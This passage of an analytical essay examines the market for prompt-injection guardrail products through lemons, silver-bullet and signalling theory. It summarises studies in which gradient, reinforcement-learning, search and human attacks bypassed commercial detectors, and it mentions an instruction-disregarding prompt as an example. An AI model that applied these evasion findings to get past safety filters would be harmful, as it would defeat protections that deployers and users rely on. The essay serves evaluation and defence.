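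Of the twelve defences, three added instructions to the model's prompt, three retrained the model on examples of attacks, four were filters of the kind sold as guardrail products, and two relied on a check that was supposed to be secret from the attacker. There were four kinds of attack. One used gradients, calculations from a model's internals that show which changes to a text will help the attack. Another trained an attacking model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for progress. A third used a language model to search for better attacks by revising earlier ones. The fourth came from people, more than 500 of whom entered an online contest with $20,000 in prizes.

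Nasr and colleagues tested each defence only with the attacks that seemed most likely to work, reasoning that a defence is not robust if any adaptive attack breaks it. Meta SecAlign, a model retrained to resist injections, had a reported attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but the search attack succeeded against it 96% of the time. Reinforcement-learning attacks succeeded 98% of the time against a defence that optimises the model's instructions to resist jailbreaks. MELON, one of the two defences with a secret check, let through 76% of attacks when the attacker knew nothing about it and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

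The four filters were detectors from Protect AI and Meta, the open-source PIGuard, and Google's Model Armor. The table gives the results with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the model behind the filter. The last column shows how many of the benchmark's ordinary tasks the agent still completed.

| Filter | Success of a fixed attack | Success of the search attack | Median tries to first success | Ordinary tasks completed |
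|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| Model Armor (Google) | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |

PIGuard was the most robust, but it still let most attacks through, and the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it as without a filter. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. Some of the researchers work for Google, which sells Model Armor, so a bias in Google's favour is unlikely to explain these results.

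A buyer who tested these filters only with a fixed attack might have concluded that every option was safe. Against GPT-5 Mini, the fixed attack never succeeded with any of the four filters, or even with no filter. The search attack succeeded 75% of the time with no filter, 49% with PIGuard, 56% with Model Armor, 75% with Prompt Guard and 81% with Protect AI. The 81% is weak evidence that Protect AI's detector made matters worse, because Nasr and colleagues left some tasks out of its test and their search varies from run to run.

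At least one human contestant succeeded at every challenge, including the 29 scenarios that the search program also attempted. The program succeeded in 69% of those 29. The best individual who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%, and two others who tried them all did worse than the program. A company that hires a single tester could therefore get a very different result depending on whom it hires.

The contest's raw success rates are hard to interpret. For five of the six models tested with Prompt Guard, a larger share of submissions succeeded with the detector on than off. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. The detector probably did not help the attackers; contestants differed in skill and effort, and some may have kept submitting variations of attacks that had already worked.

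These experiments also gave the attacker advantages that a real attacker might lack. In the filter tests, the search program saw the detector's verdict and confidence score after each attempt, whereas many commercial products return only a verdict. Someone who plants an injection on a web page may get no feedback at all, although they could practise on their own copy of the product first. The program also had 800 tries per scenario, and the researchers deliberately set no tight limit on computing power. However, most of its successes came early, with a median of between 21 and 93 tries against the four filters, depending on the filter and the model behind it.

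Nasr and colleagues warn that the percentages can't rank all 12 defences, because they tested them on different benchmarks. They also left out defences that fix an agent's plan before it reads any outside text, because in most of their scenarios an injection could not have changed which tools such an agent used, so the attack would have failed. Such designs work for fewer tasks, but a buyer can judge part of their robustness from how they are built, which is much harder with a product that has to recognise an attack from its wording.

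### Rankings that depend on the attack

Even a buyer who only wants to know which of two detectors is better may get opposite answers from two reasonable tests. *Bypassing Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Detection in LLM Guardrails* (Hackett, Birch and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors, including Microsoft's Azure Prompt Shield and two versions of Protect AI's detector, against two families of attack. The first was 12 fixed ways of disguising a text, and the second was eight algorithms that revise a text step by step in response to the detector.

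The prompt-injection test covered five of the detectors. The table shows how many of the original injections each detector caught and the average share of altered injections that got past it.

| Detector | Original injections caught | Evaded by fixed disguises | Evaded by revising algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, version 2 | 84% | 20% | 68% |
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.9% | 70% | 3% |
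| Azure Prompt Shield | 59% | 72% | 63% |
| Protect AI, version 1 | 38% | 77% | 95% |
| Vijil | 99% | 88% | 15% |

A tester who used only the disguises would recommend the newer Protect AI detector, and one who used only the revising algorithms would recommend Meta's. Vijil's detector came last on the disguises and second on the algorithms. It had an excellent result on the original injections, but a buyer could not have predicted from that how it would handle the disguises.

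If a buyer knew what mix of attacks to expect, it could weight the two columns. Protect AI's second version would let fewer attacks through than Meta's detector if more than about 56% of the attacks were disguises. But an adaptive attacker tries both families and keeps whichever works, so the larger figure in each row matters more. By that measure the two products are nearly equal, at 68% and 70%.

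Those figures are averages over several techniques. One of the 12 disguises got past every detector every time, so an attacker who used it would have succeeded whichever of these products the company had bought. Hackett and colleagues began telling the vendors about their techniques in February 2024 and published in April 2025, so current versions may do better.

The study has other limits. It counted an attack as successful if the detector classified it as harmless, even if the detector would have missed the unaltered injection too. Azure Prompt Shield missed 41% of the unaltered injections, so much of its evasion rate reflects ordinary misses. An altered text may also stop working on the model behind the detector. The researchers checked for this but say it needs more rigorous measurement. They work for Lancaster University and Mindgard, a company that sells AI security testing, and poor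 results for existing products could help Mindgard's sales. However, the reversal in the rankings does little to help sell tests, since it also shows how much a customer's result depends on which attacks the tester chooses.

Attackers can use one product to prepare an attack on another. Azure Prompt Shield returns only a verdict, but Protect AI's detector is open source, so anyone can measure how strongly each word affects its score. When researchers used that information against Azure Prompt Shield, seven of eight attack algorithms got more prompt injections past it, and the highest success rate rose from 70% to 73%. A product's robustness can therefore fall a little when someone else releases a similar open-source product.

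### Newer tests and what a pass is worth

The experiment by Chen and colleagues described earlier shows that the gap between static and adaptive results persists in a detector built in 2026. They trained the detector on pairs of web pages that were identical except for an injection. Most of the injections came from real websites. The detector blocked 94.53% of the attack pages in their original form. They then let a program revise each attack up to 64 times against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without the detector.

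The original attacks succeeded on 4% of tasks without the detector and 1.4% with it, so the detector prevented about two-thirds of the successes. The revised attacks succeeded on 93.6% of tasks without the detector and 84.2% with it, a reduction of about a tenth. When the program stopped after eight tries, the rates were 78.9% and 60.4%, a reduction of about a quarter. The detector therefore helped less the longer the attacker persisted. It also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed, from 97.9% to 91.2%.

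These results do not update the 2025 figures for commercial products. Chen and colleagues tested their own detector, and Liu left out closed commercial services. Waibl and colleagues included some commercial services, such as Azure AI Content Safety and Lakera Guard, but only in static tests.

A pass is hard to interpret because a longer test might have broken the defence. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran automated attack campaigns of 500 rounds. The strongest of the defences that relied on the model's own behaviour held for 247 to 277 rounds and then collapsed. A tester who stopped after 200 rounds would have reported no failures.

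A filter on the model's output leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks in the same study. If those attacks were independent draws from the same source, a standard statistical rule would put the true leak rate below 3/15,000, or 0.02%, with 95% confidence. But that bound applies only to the attacker who produced those attempts and the kind of leak the filter checked for, so it doesn't cover an attacker who finds a better method.

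*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports tests of Progent, a defence that restricts which tools an agent may use. The standard attack succeeded 4.2% of the time and the adaptive attack 2.6%. A competent adaptive attacker could always fall back on the standard attack, so the lower figure suggests that the adaptive attack was poor. The paper acknowledges that the result may reflect a weak attack as much as a strong defence.

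A buyer learns much more when a product fails a robustness test than when it passes. A working attack proves that the product can be beaten, and others can usually repeat it. A pass shows only that one tester, with a particular budget and set of ideas, did not find a working attack. To interpret a pass, the buyer must know how good the tester was, which may be as hard to judge as the product. A laboratory that tests many products could help by reporting how often the same tester beats the other products.

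### What Vassilev's theorem proves

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) gives a mathematical argument, in the tradition of Kurt Gödel, that a perfect guardrail is impossible. Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent finite set of mathematical rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Vassilev works at America's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which announced the result in June 2026 as proof that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every hostile prompt.

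Vassilev's theorem concerns checkers that take a statement and a proposed proof and accept only if the proof is valid. According to the theorem, for any such checker, some true statement about a prompt the policy forbids has no proof that the checker will accept.

The statement "every program that prints the prompt x is longer than n bits" is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts. Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each prints at most one prompt, while there are infinitely many forbidden prompts because adding harmless text to one always makes a longer one.

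A program could search through all forbidden prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for some prompt, and then print that prompt. The program has to contain the number n, but if n is a million, writing it down takes only 20 bits. The rest of the program might take a few thousand bits, so the whole program is much shorter than a million bits. If it ever printed a prompt, it would be a short program printing something that, according to an accepted proof, no short program can print. So the search never succeeds, and the checker accepts no proof of the statement even though it is true.

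This argument follows a result by the mathematician Gregory Chaitin about unprovable truths. Those truths concern the length of computer programs, and a guardrail can block a prompt without determining them. For example, a policy that forbids every message containing the word "bomb" forbids infinitely many messages. The theorem applies to them, yet a one-line filter blocks them all. The theorem alone therefore doesn't prove that an attack will get past every guardrail.

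Vassilev's other argument is more relevant to guardrail products. Real policies forbid meanings, such as a request for help with a crime, and people can express the same meaning in endless ways. Some sentences are ambiguous even to a careful reader. A finite set of rules is therefore likely to miss some phrasings. This is persuasive, and the experiments by Nasr and colleagues support it, but it is an argument about language that the theorem does not prove.

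Vassilev also extends the theorem to real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. That makes the number of possible prompts finite, so a complete list of forbidden ones could exist in principle. But the limits are so high that nobody could test every possible prompt.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a result closer to a buyer's problem, though it concerns programs that an agent tries to run rather than prompts. If a program's behaviour is what makes it dangerous, no automatic guardrail can block every dangerous program and also allow every safe one, except in the trivial cases where all programs are dangerous or none are. A guardrail that blocks everything is consistent with this result because it also blocks the safe programs. The result also rules out a finite blacklist that catches every dangerous program.

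Both papers give a buyer good reason to distrust a vendor that promises to stop every attack. But they don't help a buyer choose between two vendors that make no such promise, because the same limits apply to both products. An attacker might need 20 tries to beat one product and 20 million to beat the other, and that difference could decide whether a criminal bothers to attack.

NIST reports that Vassilev's practical aim is to make new attacks cost more than attackers can afford, by constantly searching for them, updating the guardrails and limiting the damage when one gets through. The theorem doesn't quantify that cost. Chen and colleagues measured something similar, and found that their detector raised the average number of tries per task from about 10 to 17, counting each failed search as 64. That result holds for one detector, one agent and one attacking program, so a buyer would need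 a comparable figure for each product on its shortlist.

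## Whether sellers know how robust their own products are

Akerlof's argument depends on sellers knowing more than buyers about the quality of what they sell. For guardrails, this means that vendors know better than their customers how many tries it takes to beat their products. If vendors know no more than their customers, the market can still fail, but for different reasons that need different remedies.

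### Grigg's market for silver bullets

Grigg (2008), in *The Market for Silver Bullets*, argued that sellers of security, like buyers, don't know how well their products work. Grigg objected to Anderson's view that security is a market for lemons, because a buyer's ignorance doesn't show that the seller knows any better. A table in the paper sets out the four combinations of informed and uninformed buyers and sellers.

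| | Buyer knows | Buyer doesn't know |
|---|---|---|
| **Seller knows** | Efficient goods | Lemons (used cars) |
| **Seller doesn't know** | Limes (insurance) | Silver bullets (security) |

Insurance is called a "lime" because the buyer knows more than the seller: customers know more about their own risks than the insurer does. "Silver bullet" is software slang for a product that people present as effective without any rational way to support the claim.

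Grigg's example is a burglar alarm. Its owner can switch it on and hear it beep, but can't tell whether it reduces burglaries. Hiring a burglar to test it wouldn't answer that question, since the burglar might be incompetent, dishonest or unlike those who try later. The alarm's maker has the same problem, because it has no special access to burglars.

Grigg stated the argument as a series of hypotheses. Buyers of security don't know enough to decide rationally (H1), sellers don't either (H2), and a market for silver bullets is one where both are true (H3). People therefore decide for reasons that have little to do with security (H4). Their main motive is to avoid blame (H5), and the victim of a breach bears the direct loss (H6). Grigg rejected the rival hypothesis (HA), that security is a market for lemons.

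Grigg's evidence for H2 was weak, consisting of anecdotes such as contracts that disclaim what the marketing promises. Grigg conceded in a note that sellers seem at first to have the advantage, because they know what their product can do, but argued that they need to know only enough to sell it. That explains why a seller might never learn how secure a product is, but it doesn't show that sellers are in fact ignorant.

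*Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (2010), a post on Grigg's blog Financial Cryptography, acknowledged the gap and proposed asking vendors how effective their products were, then comparing the answers with how often their customers suffered incidents. Forrester had just done something similar with buyers in a study commissioned by Microsoft and the security company RSA. Nearly all the companies gave their controls the same effectiveness rating, although the number and cost of their incidents varied widely.

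Grigg's test can't distinguish a vendor that knows its product is weak and lies about it from one that doesn't know. It would work better if vendors confidentially predicted how their products would do in an adaptive test before an outsider ran it.

Some writers who apply the lemons model partly agree with Grigg. In *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore call software a market for lemons but add that in many cases even the vendor doesn't know how secure its software is. TaoSecurity's *Excerpts from Ross Anderson / Tyler Moore Paper* (2007) quotes a stronger version, which calls such cases "even worse than a lemons market". A piece in the newsletter Venture in Security, written with the head of security engineering at the software company Notion, fully agrees with Grigg.

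Anderson also explained why even a diligent seller may not know how robust its product is. Suppose a program has a million bugs. An attacker finds one in a year, while the maker's much larger team of testers finds 100,000. The chance that the maker has found the attacker's bug is only 10%. A guardrail vendor may do somewhat better, because retraining a classifier on one attack can also stop similar ones, but it doesn't know how many attacks remain.

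### Putting a value on protection

Grigg gave a formula for what a security product is worth to its buyer. Let C be the average cost of a successful attack and p its probability, so that the expected loss without the product is Cp. The product reduces the cost by a share S and the probability by a share s. Its benefit b is the expected loss without it minus the expected loss with it:

b = Cp − C(1 − S) × p(1 − s) = Cp(S + s − sS)

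The term sS prevents double counting, since a product can't reduce the cost of an attack that it has already prevented.

Suppose a successful prompt injection would cost a company 400,000, and the company puts the chance of one at 5% a year, so its expected annual loss is 20,000. A vendor offers a guardrail product for 10,000 a year. The product's logs would help staff limit the damage, cutting the cost of a successful attack by a quarter (S = 0.25), and the vendor says the product stops 90% of attacks (s = 0.9). On these figures, the annual benefit is 20,000 × (0.25 + 0.9 − 0.25 × 0.9), or 18,500, which leaves the company with a net gain of 8,500 after paying for the product.

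Against a persistent attacker, the detector that Chen and colleagues built stopped only about a tenth of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. At that rate (s = 0.1), the benefit falls to 20,000 × (0.25 + 0.1 − 0.025), or 6,500, and the company loses 3,500 by buying.

Companies do harder calculations than this every day. Grigg argued that they don't do this one because nobody can supply the numbers. Attackers make the problem worse, because looking for gaps in a product changes s.

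### Why buyers end up with the same products

If nobody can work out the benefit, buyers need some other way to choose. Grigg's explanation of how they choose starts with what happens after a breach. The victim loses money directly and suffers bad publicity. Its competitors try to escape the publicity by explaining why the breach couldn't have happened to them, which Grigg calls fingerpointing.

Suppose three companies, a, b and c, use products A, B and C respectively, and nobody knows which product works. If attackers break into company a, b can say it should have used B, and c can say it should have used C. Adding B would protect a from b's criticism but not from c's, so a is safe from blame only if it uses all three products. The same is true for b and c, so if the three products together cost less than being blamed would, every company ends up with all of them.

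A company can save money by buying security products that its peers have, even if those products stop no attacks. Suppose each product costs 10,000 a year and each company has a 5% annual chance of a breach. A breach causes a direct loss of 200,000, and blame costs the company another 600,000 if it lacked something the others had. A company missing two products would spend 20,000 to buy them and avoid 30,000 in expected blame costs.

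Suppose every company has A, B and C, and a new product D costs the same as A. Replacing A with D would cut a company's chance of a breach from 5% to 3% and save it 4,000 a year in expected direct losses. But the company would have a 3% chance of being breached after dropping A, which adds 18,000 in expected blame, so it keeps A.

Grigg argues that an industry's "best practice" is often a set of this kind. Products get in largely by chance and tend to stay even when many people criticise them. Attackers can study what everyone uses. American banking regulators began to insist on two-factor login in late 2004. Within a year, before the banks had agreed on how to do it, an attack got round it from inside the customer's browser.

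The argument depends on blame hurting a company more than the breach itself. Grigg inferred this from how hard companies tried to hide breaches, which is suggestive but doesn't measure that harm. Herding can also happen when sellers know how robust their products are, as long as outsiders can't tell which product is better. Outsiders can't tell in a market for lemons either, so most companies buying the same few guardrail products would fit both theories.

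### What vendors got wrong and what they were told

The best evidence that makers misjudge their own defences comes from the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked, most of which had near-zero attack success rates in their makers' own evaluations. The makers probably believed those results, since they had little reason to publish a defence that they knew others could break. But many of them were researchers with no product to sell and no customers to learn from, so they may be a poor guide to what a vendor knows.

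Meta seems to have known about some of its detectors' weaknesses but not others. *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from DeepLearning.AI, reports that PromptGuard 2 caught 97.5% of the attacks in a private dataset while wrongly flagging 1% of harmless inputs. The detector did far worse against an adaptive attacker. Yet Meta had warned in *Prompt Guard 86M*, the documentation for its predecessor, that the earlier detector "is not immune to adaptive attacks". Meta had red-teamed earlier versions, having people attack them to find weaknesses, and had trained the detector on the results. It therefore knew what kind of attack would work, though perhaps not how often. It seems to have missed a simpler weakness. According to SC Magazine, outside researchers found an easy way to make Prompt Guard classify attacks as benign almost every time, and Meta acknowledged the flaw and began work on a fix.

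Other makers have heard about weaknesses from outsiders. *Enhancing Security in LLM Applications* (2025) examined Rebuff, a prompt injection detector. The researchers emailed the developers that one of Rebuff's checks performed poorly, and described flaws in another on the project's public page. The developers may have already known about these problems, but after the reports they knew more than most users did.

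According to Mindgard's *Bypassing Azure AI Content Safety Guardrails*, the testing company sent Microsoft a report on 4 March 2024 about ways to bypass a filter for harmful text. Microsoft acknowledged the report three days later. On 28 March, *Azure AI announces Prompt Shields for Jailbreak and Indirect prompt injection attacks* (Zarfati, 2024) introduced a detector in the same service. On 6 June, Mindgard reported that attackers could evade this detector too. Microsoft rated the problem as moderate and promised fixes, and by October it had deployed stronger mitigations.

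Mindgard's *Microsoft Azure Prompt Shield Guardrail Evasion* (2024) made the second weakness public on 24 June, so Microsoft knew about it less than three weeks before its customers could. Microsoft had a longer-lasting advantage in being able to compare the detector before and after the October changes, which customers could not do. Microsoft's *Enhance AI security with Azure Prompt Shields and Azure AI Content Safety* later promoted the product as "a strong defense against prompt injection attacks". Microsoft may have had good grounds for this claim, but customers can't check it.

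All the vendors whose products Hackett and colleagues tested knew of the bypasses before the study came out, and agreed to its publication. *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026) describes an attack that was reported to the vendors of five guards in October 2026. None had replied when the paper came out. A vendor that didn't reply may have been working on a fix, or may not have read the message.

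### What a vendor could work out

A vendor can also learn from all its customers at once. Grigg compared Barings, a bank that seemed secure until a single breach ruined it, with Visa, which suffers millions of breaches a year and stays in business. A company that has frequent losses can learn from them which protections work.

Using the earlier figures for a single buyer, a vendor with 1,000 customers would expect them to face 50 determined attackers a year and to notice 20 breaches if its product is weak, but only two or three if it is robust. The vendor could tell the difference within a year if customers reported their breaches, but those who fear blame may keep quiet.

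Some vendors also collect attacks themselves. Lakera, now part of Check Point, says it analyses more than 100,000 new attacks a day through Gandalf, a game in which people try to trick an AI model. It can run those attacks through its own product and count how many get past. How much it learns from customers probably depends on how they install the product. According to Lakera's *Introduction to AI Agent Security*, the company's platform tunes the cloud version to each application automatically, whereas customers who host the product themselves manage much of the tuning.

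Vendors choose which figures to publish. Lakera advertises a 97.7% benchmark score, a delay of under 17 milliseconds and a false positive rate of 0.16%. Buyers would learn more about robustness from a daily count of new attacks that got through before the next update, but that count would make the product look worse.

Grigg suggested asking vendors what they would most like from a competitor. Choosing its threat database would count against the silver-bullet theory, while choosing its customer list would support the theory. Lakera's promotion of its attack data points towards the first answer, but this is advertising meant to impress customers.

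This suggests that vendors, like buyers, learn more from a successful attack than from a failed one, and so know more about their products' weaknesses than about their strengths. The guardrail market may resemble Durvasula and Roughgarden's example in which sellers receive only bad news. In that example, trade either nearly collapses or continues, depending on what buyers expect.

### Lies or mistakes

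Sander Schulhoff runs the red-teaming competition HackAPrompt and worked on the study of 12 defences. In *Sander Schulhoff 2.0*, a December 2025 interview on Lenny's Podcast, he calls the claim that a guardrail catches everything "a complete lie", but says that most vendors claim 99%.

If a guardrail stopped 990 of 1,000 attacks drawn at random, its true rate would be within about one percentage point of 99%, however many attacks were possible. Schulhoff's argument that nobody can support even a claim of 99%, because GPT-5 accepts more possible prompts than anyone could test, is therefore weak. But attackers don't choose their attacks at random. Schulhoff's better objection, in *The AI Security Industry is Bullshit*, is that vendors usually test guardrails on fixed prompts that people wrote to attack other models.

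The essay also describes a typical sale, though Schulhoff admits the account is somewhat speculative. The vendor runs an automated attack tool against the customer's model, shows the outputs to the security chief, who is alarmed, and offers a guardrail to fix the problem. Schulhoff says the same tool would also break the guardrail. If so, many vendors already have a tool that can test how weak their own products are, and those that don't know have chosen not to use it that way.

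A seller who makes a false claim about a guardrail is lying only if they don't believe it. Schulhoff told Lenny's Podcast that people inside guardrail companies had spoken of fabricated statistics. These accounts are anonymous, so they can't support a charge against the whole industry, and a vendor that made up its detection rate might still not know the real one. The essay reports milder complaints, about misleading evaluations and products that work mainly in English. Later in the interview, Schulhoff attributes the problem mostly to a lack of knowledge and sees little malice. Programmers can usually be sure that a bug they have fixed will stay fixed, and people who learned security on ordinary software may expect the same of a model.

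Mindgard's *The Guardrail Credibility Gap* compares vendors' figures to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars polluted less in tests than on the road. But Volkswagen had programmed its cars to detect the test, whereas a vendor that improves its product until it does well on a well-known benchmark may honestly believe that it has made the product safer. Mindgard says that customers have come to it after finding a large gap between claimed and actual detection, which shows that the claims were wrong, though not that the vendors knew.

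Both critics have something to sell. Mindgard sells security testing, and Schulhoff ends the essay by offering courses, a certification exam and private red-teaming engagements, for which a reader who has lost faith in guardrails is a likely customer. But some of Schulhoff's advice goes against this commercial interest. Schulhoff tells companies with simple chatbots that they don't need to worry about these attacks, and that red-teaming a model on its own makes no sense for most of them.

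The essay also contains an honest mistake. Schulhoff had described an attack on CaMeL, a defence that sets limits on an agent's actions before the agent reads outside text. According to a correction dated 10 February 2026, this misrepresented the original design, and the attack doesn't work against it. If a specialist who breaks defences for a living can misjudge one, a vendor can probably misjudge its own. On the public evidence, ignorance explains more of the false claims than lying does, though some of that ignorance seems to benefit the vendors.

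### Disclosure or measurement

If vendors have information that buyers lack, a law can make them share it. Grigg pointed to the California law that forced companies to notify people whose identity data they had lost. After the data broker ChoicePoint revealed a large breach in February 2005, many similar admissions followed within a month. Grigg concluded that such breaches had been normal all along and that only the disclosure was new.

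A similar rule for guardrail products could require vendors to publish the bypass reports they receive, with the dates and what they did about them. This would take little work, because the reports already exist. Buyers still would not learn how well a product withstands a determined attacker, because in many cases nobody has measured that. Grigg warned that remedies based on sharing information achieve little where there is none to share, so someone has to measure robustness first. If only the vendor learned the result, security would become a market for lemons. Grigg counted that as progress, because warranties, brands and testing bodies would then have information to use.

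Mandatory disclosure can also discourage testing, because a vendor that must publish every internal test has a reason to run fewer of them or to hire a weak attacker. To inform buyers, a rule would therefore have to require testing as well as disclosure, and specify how strong the attacker must be.

Even if Grigg is right about everything else, vendors know how much effort they put into making their products robust. A vendor that quietly ended its research, as in the earlier example, would see the saving without knowing how robust its product was. Ignorance may keep good vendors in the market, since they can't tell that their products are good, but it doesn't stop any vendor from cutting back on research. Buyers could ask how many hours the vendor's testers spent attacking the current version and when the vendor last retrained the classifier. The vendor would know the answers, though they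 would be an imperfect guide to robustness because a vendor can waste its research budget.

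## What vendors' accuracy figures tell a buyer

Vendors usually describe a guardrail product's quality with an accuracy figure. Mindgard reports that they routinely claim 95% to 98% or more. A buyer who can't measure robustness could still learn something from the figure if vendors of weak products had trouble achieving it.

### When a signal separates good sellers from bad

Spence (1973), in *Job Market Signaling*, worked out when a costly step by a seller can inform a buyer. In his example, the sellers are job applicants and the signal is education. Some applicants produce 1 for an employer and others produce 2, but the employer can't tell them apart before hiring. A unit of education costs the less productive applicants 1, in money and effort, and the more productive ones half as much. Spence assumes that education doesn't make anyone better at the job.

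Suppose the employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Reaching y* raises an applicant's pay by 1. It costs a less productive applicant y*, so they lose by doing it if y* is above 1. It costs a more productive applicant y*/2, so they gain as long as y* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups. If the employer asked for only 0.5, everyone would get the education and the employer would learn nothing from it.

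A signal that costs bad sellers more than good ones separates the two only if the gain from sending it is greater than the cost to a good seller and less than the cost to a bad one.

In the earlier example of a guardrail market, a robust product was worth 400 to a customer and a weak one 100. A vendor with 100 customers and a finished product therefore gains 30,000 if buyers believe its product is robust rather than weak. Suppose the robust vendor can score 97% on a well-known list of attacks by spending 1,000 to run the test and make small adjustments. The weak vendor has to retrain its classifier on similar attacks first, so the same score costs it 3,000 in total. It still gains 27,000, so both vendors publish a score of 97% and buyers can't tell them apart.

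A signal that cost the robust vendor 4,000 and the weak one 40,000 would let buyers tell them apart. Warranties and bounties, under which a vendor pays when its product fails, might have costs that differ this way. A benchmark score doesn't, because a vendor can prepare for the benchmark. In Liu's study, PIGuard did far better on a benchmark that resembled its training data than on others. If buyers don't ask about false alarms, a vendor can also raise its detection rate at no cost by lowering the detection threshold.

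In an essay on how software makers could signal security, Shostack considered a similar score for ordinary programs. Every company could publish its result from RATS, a free tool that scans source code for well-known kinds of flaw. Shostack saw that the score would reward companies for changing whatever code the tool flagged, even if it was already safe, when they could have done more useful work. A vendor that spends its research budget on a public list of attacks is likewise working on its score when it could do something more useful.

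Spence noted that a characteristic may be a signal for only some kinds of job, because the abilities that make it easier to acquire may not be the ones another job needs. A high benchmark score may be decent evidence that a vendor has competent engineers and recent training data, since both make the score easier to earn. But a vendor can have both and still sell a product that fails against an attacker who adapts.

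In Spence's job-market signaling model, employers learn how productive people are after hiring them. If education stopped predicting productivity, employers would notice and stop paying more for educated workers. A guardrail buyer rarely learns of the product's failures, because a missed attack looks like ordinary traffic. Buyers could therefore keep paying extra for a score that has no connection with robustness.

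### What "97% accuracy" leaves out

A vendor that advertises "97% accuracy" may mean that its product catches 97% of attacks, which is its detection rate. In statistics, accuracy is the share of correct decisions across both attacks and harmless messages. The two figures can differ widely when attacks are rare.

Suppose a company's assistant receives a million messages, of which 100 are attacks. The guardrail product catches 97% of the attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless messages. It raises 97 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so staff who checked every alert would read about 100 harmless messages for each attack. The product's accuracy, meaning the share of all messages it classifies correctly, is 99.0%. A tool that never raised an alert would have an accuracy of 99.99%, because it would be wrong about only the 100 attacks.

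For half of the alerts to be real, the product could flag no more than about one harmless message in 10,000. Lakera advertises a false positive rate of 0.16%, which is low for this market but would still produce about 1,600 false alarms per million messages. With 97% detection, about 6% of the alerts would be real.

Accuracy alone tells a buyer little, as a comparison of real products shows. Unit 42's *How Good Are the LLM Guardrails on the Market?* tested the built-in filters of three large cloud platforms before 10 March 2025. Each platform received 123 jailbreaks and 1,000 harmless prompts, with every filter on at its strictest setting. The table gives the study's counts for the filters on incoming messages. The two accuracy columns are calculated from those counts, the first for the test's own mix of prompts and the second for traffic with 100 attacks per million messages.

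| Filter | Jailbreaks blocked, of 123 | Harmless prompts blocked, of 1,000 | Accuracy in the test | Accuracy with 100 attacks per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform 1 | 65 | 1 | 94.7% | 99.9% |
| Platform 2 | 112 | 6 | 98.5% | 99.4% |
| Platform 3 | 114 | 131 | 87.5% | 86.9% |
| No filter | 0 | 0 | 89.0% | 99.99% |

Platform 1 missed nearly half of the jailbreaks, yet its owner could truthfully advertise an accuracy of about 95%. Platform 3 caught the most jailbreaks but was less accurate than no filter at all. Platform 2 was the most accurate in the test, but Platform 1 would be the most accurate in traffic where attacks are rare, because accuracy would then depend mostly on harmless messages.

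The counts are also too small to give precise rates. One false alarm in 1,000 prompts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.6%, the rate Platform 2 recorded. Over a million messages, Platform 1 could therefore raise anywhere from a few dozen to several thousand false alarms.

False alarm rates depend on what users write about. Of Platform 3's 131 false alarms, 95 were on maths questions and 25 on requests to review code. A school that used this filter on a maths tutor would probably see a rate much higher than 13.1%, and a hotel chain would probably see a lower one. All seven false alarms on the other two platforms were on code reviews, so a software company has more reason than most buyers to test the filters on its own messages.

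Accuracy figures also depend on the threshold setting. At their strictest settings, Platform 3 caught two more jailbreaks than Platform 2 but blocked 125 more harmless prompts. A vendor could publish the detection rate from its product's strictest setting and the false alarm rate from the most lenient. Both figures would be true, so a buyer needs both rates from the same test run.

Unit 42 took its jailbreaks from JailbreakBench, a public collection, and kept the 123 out of 300 that human reviewers had judged successful. In that sense, they are harder than a random selection. But the developers of any of the three platforms could have trained their filters on them, and the attacks did not change in response to the filters.

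Unit 42 belongs to Palo Alto Networks, which sells its own AI security products and lists them in the article. Cloud platforms include their filters with their other services, so a company that sells guardrails separately benefits if buyers doubt those filters. Unit 42 withheld the platforms' names to be impartial, which makes the study less useful for attacking a particular rival but also prevents buyers from using it to choose a platform. The study is better evidence that such filters differ widely than that any of them is good or bad today.

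### How sales trials favour the vendor

A buyer could ask for a trial to try to settle these questions directly. According to Mindgard, such trials usually combine up to three kinds of test, and the vendor influences all of them.

Vendors often supply their own test set, built from open-source data and attack tools. Many of its prompts are obvious, such as a request for bomb-making instructions or an order to disregard previous instructions, and any competent guardrail should catch them. Vendors also point to independent benchmarks and say they didn't train their classifiers on them. Mindgard accepts this may be true, but thinks vendors have almost certainly made sure their products do well on the major benchmarks. A vendor can do that without training on the benchmark's prompts, for instance by testing several versions of its classifier and releasing the one that scores best.

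Customers can also test the product by attacking it themselves. Many don't know how to write realistic attacks, so they ask the vendor, who ends up designing the customer's test as well. Mindgard calls the overall effect "marking your own homework".

Mindgard gives no names or numbers for the trials it describes, and it sells the independent testing it recommends. It also says that in its work for customers it has yet to see a guardrail that nobody could bypass, which is what a testing company would want buyers to hear. But the experiments by Nasr and colleagues and by Liu also showed that good results on fixed tests can mislead, so that point doesn't depend on Mindgard's claims.

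Mindgard's *Who Guards the Guardrails?* (2026) suggests that buyers ask which attacks, datasets and thresholds the vendor used to get an accuracy figure, and whether the attacks adapted. It also suggests asking whether anyone independent checked the result, whether the test covered the buyer's own system, and how testing will continue once the product is in use.

A buyer learns more from the result of a tester who kept changing the attacks until something worked than from the names of a vendor's datasets. Even a weak vendor can easily name impressive datasets, but it would have to improve its product to get a good result from such a tester.

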